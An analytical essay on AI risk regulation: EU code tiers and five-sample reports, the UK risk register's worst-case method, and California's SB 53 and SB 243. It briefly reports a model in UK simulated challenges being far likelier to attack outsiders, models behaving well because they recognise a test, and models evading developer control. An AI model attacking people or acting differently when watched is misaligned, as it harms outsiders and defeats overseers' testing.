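The decision under Measure 4.1 may depend less on these estimates than the order of the steps suggests. For each of the four named risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It can choose to add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or the risk estimates. It must consider its risk estimates when it decides, but the code does not specify how much weight to give them.

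Ability and risk can change separately, so tiers based on ability alone can miss differences in risk. A model that can find flaws in power-grid software is in the same tier whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 was far more likely than Mythos 5.1 to attack outsiders, but these tiers would not separate the two models if their abilities are similar. However, developers can test abilities before release, while behaviour is harder to test because a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test.

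Developers set these tiers themselves. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees some protection in requiring them to do so in advance, because this makes it harder to relax a limit just before a release. Developers can still revise their frameworks, but they must record what they changed and why.

Letting each developer choose its own methods also makes the results hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds this problem in evaluations of biological risk, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind a safety claim, such as when a company stopped testing. Making those decisions visible, without dictating them, would help a regulator see why two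 estimates differ, but the regulator would still have to judge which was better.

### Five transcripts and one death

Before release, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The developer must justify accepting the risk and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, along with any other transcripts that materially affect the understanding of the risk.

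Random selection prevents a developer from sending only its most flattering examples, but five samples are too few to estimate how often a model misbehaves with much precision. If a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples shows it. Five clean samples are compatible, at 95% confidence, with misbehaviour in up to 45% of runs. The samples are more useful for checking how the developer scored its tests, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. The public sees much less, since developers have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

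After release, developers describe individual cases in incident reports. A developer that has good reason to suspect its model led to someone's death must normally report it within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report describes the harm, the victim and the chain of events. The developer can later add a root cause analysis and any patterns it has found, including figures on near misses.

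Developers find incidents partly through police reports, news stories and social media, so a report could reveal a hazard that no scenario covered. However, such a report does not show how many people used the model safely.

A taskforce of companies that have signed the code held its fourth meeting in July 2026. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), by CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital policy, reports that the AI Office explained how developers could analyse real use of a model to supplement pre-release tests. Participants also discussed clauses that let a company take more risk if a competitor has released something unsafe. The AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Such a clause can change the decision under Measure 4.1 even when the estimated risk stays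 the same.

CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the March meeting, which covered forecasts and how to write realistic scenarios of manipulation, for example through chatbots or widely distributed AI content, and use them to design tests.

Participants also considered combining companies' forecasts of when AI will reach more dangerous levels of ability. If four companies' forecasts are typically wrong by 12 months and their errors are independent, the average of the four will typically be wrong by six months. Averaging doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. The companies would first have to agree on one event to forecast, because each defines its own levels and their forecasts may be about different events.

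### Britain's reasonable worst case

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a government assessment of the country's most serious risks, written for people who plan for emergencies. Nearly every figure in it depends on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk once highly unlikely extremes have been excluded. This is close to Haugen and Rausand's worst credible scenario.

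Each risk belongs to a government department or another public body. According to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), expert groups on subjects such as natural hazards, cyber security and human behaviour first help inform the scenario. Once the scenario is agreed, the department fills in a spreadsheet on its likelihood and impact.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes five likelihood bands for scoring risks, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five impact levels, from minor to catastrophic. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, has a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%.

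That likelihood covers the next five years, but the register assesses malicious risks over two years because they change faster. A cyberattack with a 3% chance over two years is in the 1–5% band. At a constant rate, its chance over five years would be about 7%, so a flood with the same yearly chance would be one band higher. A reader comparing the two on the register's chart could easily conclude that the flood was more likely.

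The method's main weakness is that one scenario represents a whole range of events. Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, and the second also has a 50% chance of killing 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 100 for the first hazard and 600 for the second, but both get the same score because they have the same worst case. The choice of scenario is also partly circular, since a department has to exclude scenarios that are too unlikely before it formally estimates any likelihoods.

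In the 2017 register, the scenario for a new infectious disease involved several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths, while the far deadlier pandemic scenario was about influenza. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. In July 2024, the Covid-19 inquiry's first report recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios and assessing a wider range for each risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review that the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021, similarly recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. Writing several scenarios for each risk would show more of the risk curve, but departments would have to keep the probabilities consistent, which Tetlock's experts failed to do when they imagined the break-up of Canada.

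AI does not fit easily into this system. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem rather than a sudden event. The government assesses 26 such risks separately. The guide to the 2026 edition still describes AI as a chronic risk that also makes other risks worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The guide does not list loss of control among the most significant risks.

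Treating AI as an influence on other risks makes sense for cyberattacks, because a hospital has to restore its computers whoever or whatever attacked them. It works less well when an AI agent causes an emergency by itself, because responders would also need to know how to stop the agent. Three months after the register appeared, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by the UK's AI minister, announced a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. The government had therefore decided to prepare for this kind of event without first giving it a prominent score.

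### California's two laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks.

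The law gives numbers for the size of the harm but not for its probability. A risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", and a developer could reasonably ask whether a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million qualifies.

The words "single incident" in SB 53 exclude many harms that are large in total. The AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came to nearly $1 billion, spread over thousands of complaints. Even if the total rose tenfold, the average complaint would be far below the threshold. One huge event does warrant different treatment, because it can overwhelm hospitals or bankrupt the company responsible. But SB 53 leaves out most of the AI harms that have already happened, so it is not a complete list of the harms that matter.

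SB 243, signed two weeks later, began with individual cases. Megan Garcia testified for the bill after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI became public shortly before the legislature passed the bill. The law covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

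Legislators could justify these requirements without knowing how often chatbots contribute to suicides, because the requirements are a small burden compared with a death. But they needed to know where the protection fails, and the Raines' case suggests that a chatbot could make every referral the law requires and still continue a dangerous conversation.

Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026. From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A law prompted by individual deaths will therefore produce an aggregate metric. The number could rise because more users are in distress, because the software detects distress better, or because it shows the same person a helpline number repeatedly. It would be less ambiguous if companies also reported how many different people received a referral and how many used the chatbot.

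The table applies the four sets of rules to three invented harms, assuming in each case that AI contributed.

| Harm | EU code | UK register | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biological attack kills 1,000 people | Scenarios and estimates before release | Included among attacks, whatever AI's role | Above the threshold | Not covered |
| A teenager dies after months of talking to a companion chatbot | Report within 10 days if the developer suspects its model led to the death | Too small for an entry | Below the threshold | Covered |
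| Callers using cloned voices take $15,000 from each of 10,000 families | Assessed only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | Not a sudden national emergency | No single incident is large enough | Not covered |

The frauds in the last row would cost $150 million. The callers would be breaking ordinary criminal law, but a developer could follow all of these rules without estimating how much its model added to the losses.
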